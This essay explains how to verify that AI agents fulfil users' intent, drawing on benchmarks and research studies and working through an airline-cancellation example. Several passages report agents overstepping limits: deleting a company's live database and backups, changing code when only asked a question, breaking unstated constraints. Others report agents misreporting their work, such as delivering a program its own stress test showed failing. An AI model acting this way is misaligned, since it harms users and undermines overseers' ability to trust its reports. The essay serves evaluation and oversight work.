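A benchmark's designers can measure the share because they decide what the imaginary user meant. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or producing a sales report. Each task has one complete request and six versions that leave something out or make it ambiguous. The missing or ambiguous part could be the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do.

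The intended task was the same in all seven versions of the request. Software checked whether the agent completed the task. It separately checked whether the agent respected the constraints, including any that the request no longer mentioned. Five models each ran in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Request | Completed | Completed within the constraints | Share of completed runs within the constraints |
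|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | 99% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 91% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 92% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 47% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

Almost all the runs that passed the completion check also respected the constraints when the request included them, but none did when the request left them out. The completion rate was nearly the same in both cases, so an operator who watched only that number would have missed the difference.

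The zero isn't an estimate for ordinary requests, because the researchers gave the agents tools that could break the constraints and used their own specification in place of a real user's intent. There is good reason not to blame an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about, but the result still isn't what the user meant.

### Where A and M come apart

The airline examples in this table are invented.

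| Cause | Example | Why a check could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | A customer with two Friday flights asks to cancel "the Friday one", and the agent picks the wrong one | The agent did cancel a Friday flight |
| Unstated condition | A customer asks for the cheapest flight to Madrid and gets one with a 14-hour stop | No other flight was cheaper |
| Extra actions | The agent changes a flight as requested and also moves the customer's hotel booking | The check covers only the flight |
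| Changed mind | The customer writes "wait, leave it for now" while the agent is working | The check uses the first message |
| Instructions from someone else | An email that the customer forwards contains the line "upgrade to business class", which she didn't write | The conversation contains a request for an upgrade |
| Request that defeats its own purpose | A customer cancels a delayed flight to get her money back, but would have received more if she had waited for the airline to cancel it | The cancellation and the smaller refund both follow the rules |

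These mistakes can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment, but its instructions didn't confine it to that environment. It deleted the company's live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

Ji and colleagues built 69 tasks from real incidents and documented software behaviour, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and its target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The agents ran without asking for approval. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted either changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. (The paper's abstract gives the same range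 for all runs, so it isn't clear which is right.)

Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the target was vague. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made them more cautious. The results show that agents tend to guess when they could ask, but the error rates don't describe everyday work because most of the requests were vague by design.

### How a check inherits the agent's mistake

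A check that takes its expected values from the run can miss a misread request, just as it can miss a miscalculated refund. Suppose the agent wrongly summarises the mother's message as "cancel the Friday flight", and software turns that summary into the expected result. The check will then confirm that the booking has no seats on that flight, which is what the agent produced. If the agent misreads 50 of 1,000 requests but carries out all 1,000 as it understood them, the 50 misread requests will pass along with the rest.

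A second model could interpret the request, but it might make the same mistake if it saw the whole conversation, because the agent's question and the customer's "yes" both favour the agent's reading. The airline could instead show it only the customer's first message and the booking, and ask it to list every result the customer might plausibly have wanted. If the listed results affected different passengers, the check should report that the request is unclear.

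Facts from outside the conversation can help more. For example, if the daughter had already checked in for Friday's flight, the airline would have good evidence that she still planned to travel.

### What clarifying questions gain and what they cost

An agent that receives an incomplete request can ask about it, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses into these three categories. Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time than asking a question, and the user can still correct it. But if the agent is making a cancellation that the airline can't reverse, the user has to see the assumption before the agent acts.

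*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps agents to ask the user questions, using the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each description, removing important details, then played a user who could answer from the original. When agents had to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more of the shortened problems than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

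The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. Even when the prompt described questions as critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none about 18% of the shortened problems, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. These models are now old. The simulated user was also probably more cooperative than a real one, and it had information about which files needed changing.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 60.5% of those with one detail missing and 38.7% of those with two missing. When it could question a simulated user, those rates rose by 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points, respectively.

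Pu and colleagues also suggest that a vague phrase, such as "the file", can be harder to handle than a missing detail. The agent may confidently assume the wrong meaning, whereas an obvious gap might prompt it to ask. "The Friday flight" is a phrase of this kind. However, agents in AM-Bench succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, so the evidence is mixed.

Asking the user questions helps less when a request omits constraints than when it omits the goal. Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by replacing each run that included a question with results from the complete version of the task. They estimated that answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The second gain is small because agents rarely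 asked about constraints, and a missing prohibition is harder to notice than a missing goal.

The software around the model also strongly affected how often agents asked questions about incomplete requests. They asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in one program and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

Every question interrupts the user and delays the work, and Pu and colleagues note that too many can make users lose confidence in the agent. Many questions are also unhelpful. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn questions in everyday language into database queries. When allowed ten clarifying questions, an agent asked an average of 4.8 that matched real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 incomplete programming tasks and found that irrelevant answers can cancel out what the agent learns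 from extra questions.

Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for it on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask on about 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. Some other methods that asked at similar rates were much worse at telling vague instructions from clear ones.

An agent can also ask the user fewer questions by looking things up first. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking the user for what it couldn't find there. It obtained almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, with about four questions per task instead of six.

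The value of a clarifying question to the airline depends on the mistakes it could prevent. Suppose the agent misreads one in 50 requests to cancel a flight on a shared booking, and each mistake costs $300 to fix. A question that prevents these mistakes saves an average of $6 per request, which justifies taking a few seconds of the customer's time. The same question would hardly be worth asking before the agent sends a copy of a receipt.

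### Misread intent in real programming sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The logs came from 1,639 repositories and ran from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed every breakdown that the developer had objected to or corrected. A second pass rejected almost half for lack of support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

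The agent misread the developer's intent in 27% of the breakdowns. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that loaded more content as the user scrolled. GPT-5.4 attributed 44% of these misreadings to an incomplete or ambiguous instruction. Its labels for causes matched the experts' on only 72% of a sample, but the 44% figure suggests that clearer requests wouldn't prevent every misunderstanding.

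Breaking an explicit constraint was more common, at 38% of the breakdowns, and in 10% the agent went beyond what the developer had asked for. For example, agents sometimes took a question about the code as permission to change it. (A breakdown could belong to more than one category.)

About 90% of the breakdowns did no more than waste the developer's effort or reduce their trust, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The harm was limited partly because developers were watching. The logs show a resolution for 9.3% of the breakdowns. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself.

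These figures can't show how often agents misread intent, because a breakdown appears in the data only if the developer objected in the conversation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who rewrites the code without comment leaves no trace in these logs. The developers also made their logs public, so they may not be typical.

### Salesforce's one in seven

In *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success*, the business software company Salesforce reports that it analysed transcripts of interactions its logs had recorded as successes and found that nearly one in seven had failed the user.

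The post gives no sample size or dates, and doesn't say who judged the transcripts or how often the judges agreed. Salesforce sells AI agents, and the post promotes the company's own method for evaluating them. The post also counts an interaction as a failure if it was too slow, too wordy or too hard to verify, so the share that missed the user's intent could be much smaller than one in seven.

Salesforce's training unit *Evaluate AI Agent Value* has a separate category called "User Intent Not Met" but doesn't report how many failures belonged to it. The unit describes a user who asks for the stock level of a top-selling product. The agent replies that it can't access the inventory database and directs the user to a dashboard. This counts as a technical success even though the user doesn't get the number. The agent understood the request, so access to the database would help more than a better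 understanding of intent.

Salesforce's advice to read 50 sessions that the logs record as successful is more useful than its statistic. If the sample were random and seven of the sessions turned out to be failures, the true failure rate among sessions logged as successful would probably be between 7% and 26%. But reviewers would still have only the transcripts, and the transcript of the Friday flight looks fine, so they would also need to see the passenger list.

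### What users' behaviour can show

People's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Gabriel notes that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that someone may click a link without benefiting from it or acting on their values.

A customer's "yes" to a confirmation question is evidence of intent only if a customer who wanted something else would have been less likely to say it. Suppose an airline's agent asks a mother travelling with her daughter, "Shall I cancel the Friday flight?" She might say yes whether she wanted to cancel one seat or both, so the airline can't tell from her answer which she meant. If the agent instead asked, "This will cancel two seats, yours and your daughter's. Is that right?", she would probably say yes only if she wanted to cancel both.

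Even a good question doesn't help if users approve without reading it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test would be how often they approve clearly wrong requests.

A correction such as "No, only my seat" is strong evidence that the agent misunderstood the user, and it also reveals the missing condition. An undone action is weaker evidence. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 programming sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' final saved changes. Some of the rest was probably faulty, but developers also discard working code when their plans change. If an action can't be undone, the fact that the user didn't undo it is no evidence that they were happy with it.

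A customer who asks an airline's AI agent for the same thing again may not have got what she wanted, especially if she adds a condition. But regular travellers also make similar requests for new trips, so the airline would have to check whether both requests concern the same booking.

Customers often rate a conversation as soon as it ends. The mother might have given the agent five stars for its quick reply and the $412 refund, because she didn't yet know about her daughter's seat. A rating after the trip would be more informative.

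**Silence.** Suppose 90% of runs do what the user meant. Of the users whose intent the agent missed, 20% complain, and so do 1% of satisfied users. Out of 1,000 runs:

- 900 meet the user's intent, and 9 of these users complain, leaving 891 silent.
- 100 miss it, and 20 of these users complain, leaving 80 silent.

Of the 971 users who are silent, 891 got what they meant, so silence raises the airline's confidence in a run from 90% to about 92%. A complaint is more informative, because only nine of the 29 users who complain got what they meant, which lowers the airline's confidence to 31%.

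The value of silence depends on how many dissatisfied users would complain:

| Share of failed users who complain | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 98.9% |

The share of customers who would have complained about a mistake grows over time. On the evening of the run, the mother wouldn't yet know about a mistake, so her silence is no evidence that the agent understood her. By Saturday, almost any parent whose child couldn't board on Friday would have called the airline. If 90% of such customers would have complained by then, silence raises confidence that the agent understood the request to nearly 99%. The airline should therefore wait until a customer would have discovered a mistake before it treats silence as a good sign.

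It also needs a reliable starting figure. The 90% here is invented, but a real airline could estimate the actual figure by asking a random sample of customers after their trips whether they got what they wanted.

### When the user hasn't decided

What a user meant may not have a clear boundary, because people often make requests before they have settled the details. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial and which people fill in later. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced.

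Suppose a customer tells the airline's agent, "Find me something nicer for the trip home." She may have no view on whether a window seat is nicer than an earlier arrival. If she has none and the agent chooses the window seat, it would be wrong to say either that she meant this or that she didn't. If she likes the seat afterwards, her approval is a new decision and doesn't prove that she wanted a window seat when she asked.

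The airline can still check such a run against any conditions she had settled, like her travel date and budget. It can check whether the agent told her what it had chosen and what the alternatives were, and whether she can still change the booking at little cost. It can also record whether she accepted the seat once she knew about the earlier flight.

The mother's case is different because she already knew her daughter was flying on Friday. If the agent had asked whether to cancel one seat or both, she could have answered immediately.

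## Combining the evidence into a verdict

The claim that an agent completed a task safely and as the user intended combines at least seven smaller claims. Some can be false even when most are true, so it's better to check each separately.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Source independent of the agent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps ran | A span for each step and a matching entry from the tool | The tool's own log | A step in the trace that the tool never received |
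| The effects took hold | The new values, read after the run | The system of record | The old value, still there after any normal delay |
| Nothing else changed | A comparison of the data before and after the run | The change history in the system of record | A change outside the agreed task |
| The rules allowed each action | A decision for each action, with the rule and the facts | The policy engine, or the person who approved it | An action that the rules prohibit |
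| The report is accurate | A record that matches each statement in the report | The system of record and the tools' logs | A record that conflicts with a statement |
| The result fits the request | Conditions taken from the user's own words | The original message, read by someone other than the agent | A condition that the result doesn't meet |
| The result fits the intention | An answer that separates the plausible meanings | The user, or facts about the user's situation | A correction from the user |

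A tool's reply isn't enough to establish the effects. *When Tools Lie* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes tools that return success when a change has reached one copy of a database but not the copies that the agent will read. The airline should therefore read the booking from an up-to-date copy. *Silent Success* (2026), a blog post for engineers published on the same site a few weeks earlier, instead recommends treating the tool's reply as the authoritative record.

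Some checks require comparing two sources. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updated a spending report and replied that it was done. The saved report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account lookup in the trace had returned $1,832.48. Neither number looks wrong by itself. The paper's system, SAURON, searches both the final state and the trace, and it checks each finding against its source before the finding can support a verdict. In a test on 637 pairs of runs, each pair with one faulty and one clean run, SAURON detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. The researchers had planted the faults, and natural ones may be harder to find.

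### Established, contradicted or unknown

A claim is established if evidence of the required kind supports it, and contradicted if reliable evidence conflicts with it. Otherwise it is unknown. The verdict on the whole run is "contradicted" if any claim is contradicted, "established" if all seven are established, and "unknown" otherwise.

Suppose the airline checks 1,000 runs and finds 700 established, 50 contradicted and 250 unknown. The true success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Counting the unknown runs as successes gives 95%, and would give a team judged on its success rate a reason to keep fewer records. Leaving them out gives 93%, which is fair only if the unknown runs succeeded about as often as the others. They may not have, because a crash that makes a run fail can also destroy its records.

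*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts similar rules into software. Language models propose and run the checks, but ordinary software computes the verdict. Each requirement specifies whether a record of the run is enough to decide whether it was met or the verifier must inspect the delivered result. A check that crashes or times out adds no support. The model that writes the requirements for the final result sees only the task and the starting conditions, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".

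In one case, an agent's fast program for a matrix calculation passed all of the benchmark's tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which the program violated a condition stated in the task. The agent's own stress test had already shown a failure of this kind, but the agent delivered the program anyway.

Sun and colleagues also had the verifier choose among five recorded attempts at each of 36 command-line tasks that had both passing and failing attempts. It ranked a passing attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model to score transcripts. A tie for first place counted as a success if it included a passing attempt, which favours a method that gives only a few grades. In two of its six misses, the verifier took the expected values from the agent's own finished work and therefore accepted a failing attempt.

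SAURON has only two verdicts, "met" and "unmet", and marks any criterion it can't resolve as unmet. This is a safe default when the verdicts are rewards for training an agent. But it loses information useful to an airline, which needs to issue a new payment if a refund failed but check again if nobody could confirm the refund.

### When the records can't settle a claim

More analysis won't always turn an unknown into a definite verdict. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact condition for when evidence is sufficient. Let φ(τ) be the evidence that remains from a run τ, and let c(τ) be the truth about some claim. The evidence is sufficient for that claim if, for any two possible runs,

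φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Evidence can settle a claim only if the claim is true in every run that would leave that evidence, or false in every such run. If it is true in one and false in another, no check of that evidence can be right about both.

Suppose a second mother, whose daughter is also staying in Lisbon, sends the same message, gives the same "yes" and receives the same $412. This time the agent did what the mother meant, but her run leaves the airline with the same records as the first mother's, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

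### Joining the records

Evidence from several systems is useful only if it concerns the same run and the same object. For the daughter's seat, the joined record might look like this:

```
run            R-20871, conversation C-5521
model          model-x, version 2026-09-30
instructions   booking-agent, revision 41
policy         cancellation-rules, revision 2026-09-14
decision       7f3c0191: allow
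tool call      cancel_seat, span 9b1e
object         booking K7QX2M, seat 14B, passenger B
before, after  confirmed, cancelled
```

A shared run identifier connects the trace, the policy decision and the change in the booking system. The identifier alone isn't enough, because this run cancelled two seats and evidence about seat 14A doesn't settle a claim about seat 14B.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested how much links between claims, evidence and traces matter. They swapped parts between valid records, for example by pairing a claim with another claim's evidence. Software detected 18% of the swapped claims when it had a citation and a separate trace, and only 23% when a shared run identifier was added. It detected 99% when each receipt recorded the claim's exact position in the agent's output and a hash covering the claim, its evidence and the trace together.

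A valid receipt doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. A simple word-matching test accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. A stronger test, run on separate examples, wrongly accepted 7% of the unsupported claims.

Version numbers help people compare runs fairly. In an earlier study of simulated sales by Zhu and Chang, a safeguard seemed to improve the results. When they later audited the comparison, they rejected it because the agents with the safeguard had used a different offer format from the agents without it. An airline that changes its model and its instructions on the same day will also struggle to tell which change caused a rise in complaints.

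Identifiers also can't reveal a run that left no record. Zhu and Chang address this with a signed manifest that lists every run that should take place, written before any of them starts. In a test with 30 simulated sales, they removed the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, but the verifier returned "inconclusive" for completeness because the manifest listed 30. An airline can't list its customers' requests in advance, but it could issue a numbered ticket as each request arrives, though it still wouldn't know about a request that never reached the ticketing software.

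### Ledgers of claims and evidence

A claim-to-evidence ledger stores each claim with the records that support or contradict it. Kim, Miao and Liu built one for coding agents in *LEDGER* (2026). Their program runs beside the agent and draws a graph with labelled links, such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links from the final claim back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

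In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its tests passed. It then checked how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and ran a second set of tests. The final report mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which tests covered which behaviour. A language model draws many of the graph's links, so some may be wrong. Kim and colleagues present the graph as an aid to review, but they offer only two case studies and don't measure whether the graph saves reviewers time or helps them find more errors.

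*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) uses a ledger to find what a set of checks has missed. The ledger marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, meaning that none of the checks in use could settle it. Huang applied several checks to 456 telecom runs from τ²-bench, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

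| Checks applied so far | Runs flagged by at least one |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own test of the result | 231 |
| Plus 19 written rules | 391 |
| Plus a check that the agent's evidence supported its actions | 401 |
| Plus a model trained to predict failure | 407 |

In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of her 15 gigabytes, told her she had plenty left, and then sold her another gigabyte for $2. The run broke none of the rules, including the one that required the agent to look up her usage before the sale. The third check flagged the run because the agent's own evidence contradicted its reason for selling.

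The 49 runs that no check flagged may still contain faults that none of the checks could detect. A flag doesn't prove a fault, and the predictive model was the only check that flagged six of the runs. The model and the benchmark flagged the same 161 runs, far more than the 93 expected by chance. Huang doesn't treat this overlap as independent confirmation, because the model was trained on the benchmark's verdicts. The model also flagged none of the 30 runs in which the agent broke a rule by restoring a phone line after its contract had ended, and the benchmark had passed 22 of them.

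Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the software around an agent should refuse to mark a task complete without hard evidence. They mean evidence the software can verify without trusting the agent's reasoning, such as the results of rerunning a set of tests. Few agent products seem to have this requirement. The researchers found it in the documentation of two of the 12 public agent systems they checked.

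The agent's report can also make checking easier. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming completion state what the claim concerns, which conditions it checked, which record supports the claim and what is still unverified. The airline's agent might then have written, "I cancelled seat 14A (you) and seat 14B (your daughter) on Friday's flight. The booking system shows both as cancelled. I have sent a refund of $412, which may take a few days to arrive." The mother would probably have noticed the mistake at once, perhaps in time for the airline to restore the seat.

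### The Friday flight, claim by claim

On the evening of the run, the airline could fill in the table like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The steps ran | The trace matches the booking and payment logs | Established |
| The effects took hold | Both seats are cancelled, and the refund is on its way | Established for the seats, unknown for the refund |
| Nothing else changed | The run changed seats 14A and 14B and paid a refund | Unknown, because the request may not have covered 14B |
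| The rules allowed each action | The policy engine allowed all three actions | Established, if one "yes" can cover both cancellations |
| The report is accurate | The flight and the amount match the records | Established |
| The result fits the request | She wrote "my flight", and the booking has two passengers | Unknown |
| The result fits the intention | She said yes to a question that didn't mention her daughter | Unknown |

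The verdict on the run is "unknown", even if the refund arrives. The airline could reach that verdict without waiting for a complaint and ask the mother about seat 14B before someone else buys it. Once she replies that her daughter is still flying, the verdict becomes "contradicted".

As soon as it had looked up the booking, the agent could have asked the mother, "This booking has two seats on Friday's flight, yours and your daughter's. Should I cancel only yours, or both?" She would have answered "only mine", and the agent would have left her daughter's seat alone. Her answer would also have let the airline check the result, expecting 14A to be cancelled and 14B unchanged.

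### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides them into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim may be that the system is safe outright or only under stated constraints. For example, the airline might claim that its agent is safe for shared bookings as long as it names every passenger before it cancels a seat.

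*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a fuller version, using a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It adds warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim. The conclusion is only that, once RobotCorp has added certain controls and shown that they work, it could make the case that the agent is ready for use.

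Warrants and defeaters would have helped with the Friday flight:

- **Claim:** the customer wanted both seats cancelled.
- **Evidence:** she said yes when the agent asked about the Friday flight.
- **Warrant:** a customer who wanted to keep one of the seats would have said no.
- **Defeater:** the question didn't mention the second seat, so she might have said yes either way.

Her "yes" would be recorded in the table of seven claims as evidence, but the table has no place for the assumption that makes a "yes" meaningful. Someone who had to write that assumption down might have noticed it was false.

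The table covers a single run, whereas a safety case covers a system over many runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends that a safety case's main claim specify the versions of the system and its model, the range of tasks, the tools and the acceptable level of risk. It also warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the sources share a cause of failure. Verdicts on single runs can serve as evidence in a safety case, but after the airline changes its model, the old verdicts are evidence about a system it no longer uses.

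### How much checking is enough

Full verification can cost more than the task. SAURON cost about $298 to grade 100 personal-assistant runs, or about $3 each, and someone also has to write the criteria, which averaged 26 per task. If an airline run costs $0.40, a $3 check would cost more than seven times as much as the run. Verification can also be slow. When Sun and colleagues attached their verifier to a working agent, tasks took about ten times as long. But with one attempt at each of 87 command-line tasks, the agent completed 73 with the verifier and 63 without it.

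The cost of the run is the wrong comparison, though, because the check is there to prevent harm. A check pays for itself if

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance of a failure, d is the share of failures that the check detects, H is the harm that detection prevents and c is the cost of the check. With a 4% failure rate, 97% detection and a cost of $3, the harm prevented has to exceed about $77 per failure (ignoring the cost of false alarms). A child without a seat could easily cost the airline more than that, but a missing copy of a receipt would not.

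H also depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. Finding a wrong seat assignment the next day prevents most of the harm, but finding a cancelled seat after the plane has filled prevents much less. Most of the checking should therefore happen before an action that is hard to reverse.

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Before the action | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a copy of a receipt | The customer asks again | No extra check | Review a random sample |
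| Change a seat assignment | Staff can usually change it back | Apply the rules automatically | Read every booking back |
| Cancel a seat on a shared booking | Another customer may buy the seat | Ask a question that names each passenger | Read every seat back, and have a person look into any unknown |
| Cancel a school group's 40 seats | Forty people may be stranded | Have a person approve the passenger list | Check all seven claims and contact the organiser |

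Keeping evidence takes far fewer resources than judging it. Zhu and Chang's receipts added 0.021% to the time the model took and used about 10 kilobytes per sale, so an airline can keep receipts for every run and save the more demanding checks for the runs that need them.

The objection is stronger when the only way to check the work is to do it again. If an agent reviews 240 mathematical proofs, a person who rereads all of them to check its work has saved no time. The person could reread a random sample, but would have to accept some uncertainty about the rest.

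### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the airline picks 300 runs at random, has people review them and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

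For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Surgeons have the same problem with new operations, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns them not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

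| Random runs reviewed, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the airline handles 10,000 runs a month, a 1% bound allows about 100 failures. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the kind of run that the airline sampled. If just ten of the 300 runs cancelled a seat on a shared booking, and all ten reviews were clean, the upper bound for those cancellations is 26%. The airline should draw a separate, larger sample of its riskiest actions.

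Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than they seem to. One of Huang's rules applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so Huang counts the tasks instead and gets an upper bound of 2.6%.

Reviewers also miss failures, so the 1% bound covers only the failures they would recognise. If they recognise half of all failures, the bound on all failures is 2%. A clean sample of transcripts is almost no evidence about failures that transcripts don't show, like the Friday flight.

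Checking all seven claims on the same 300 runs gives a tighter bound. If no run fails any claim, the 1% bound applies to all seven claims together. If the airline instead reviewed a different 300 runs for each claim, it would have to add the seven bounds, which gives 7%. The chances that each bound is wrong would also add up, so its confidence in the 7% figure could be as low as 65%.

### Deciding which runs to review

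The airline can estimate how often runs fail from a random sample, but the sample will contain few of the failures. To find more of them, the airline can use a detector to choose which runs people should read. Suppose 400 of its 10,000 runs are false successes, and the detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs.

| | False successes | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
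| Flagged | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 9,120 | 9,280 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Only a third of the 720 flagged runs are false successes, even though the false-alarm rate is just 5%, because good runs far outnumber bad ones. Reading all 720 would take 60 hours at five minutes each. That is still a good use of reviewers' time, since 720 runs picked at random would contain only about 29 false successes.

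A detector's results on a test set can be misleading if failures are much more common there than in ordinary work. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested an agent that compares written claims with their evidence and sends doubtful ones back to the author. It sent back 1,270 of 1,435 problem claims and 295 of 900 supported ones, so 81% of its flags were correct. But problem claims made up 61% of that test set, while only 4% of the airline's runs are false successes. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the airline would get about 3,500 flags, of which only a tenth would be correct.

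| Detection and false-alarm rates | Flagged | Share of flags that are right | Failures not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's detector (60% and 5%) | 720 | 33% | 160 |
| Chen and colleagues (88.5% and 32.8%) | about 3,500 | 10% | 46 |
| Sanayei and colleagues (97% and 2%) | 580 | 67% | 12 |

The last two rows apply rates from other kinds of work to the airline, so they illustrate the calculation but don't predict what either system would achieve there. Running SAURON on all 10,000 runs at $3 each would cost $30,000, not including the cost of having people read the flagged runs.

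The airline shouldn't assume that all 9,280 unflagged runs succeeded. About 1.7% of them are false successes, compared with 4% before the detector sorted the runs. If people also reviewed 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs, they would expect to find about five failures, enough for a rough estimate of how many the detector missed.
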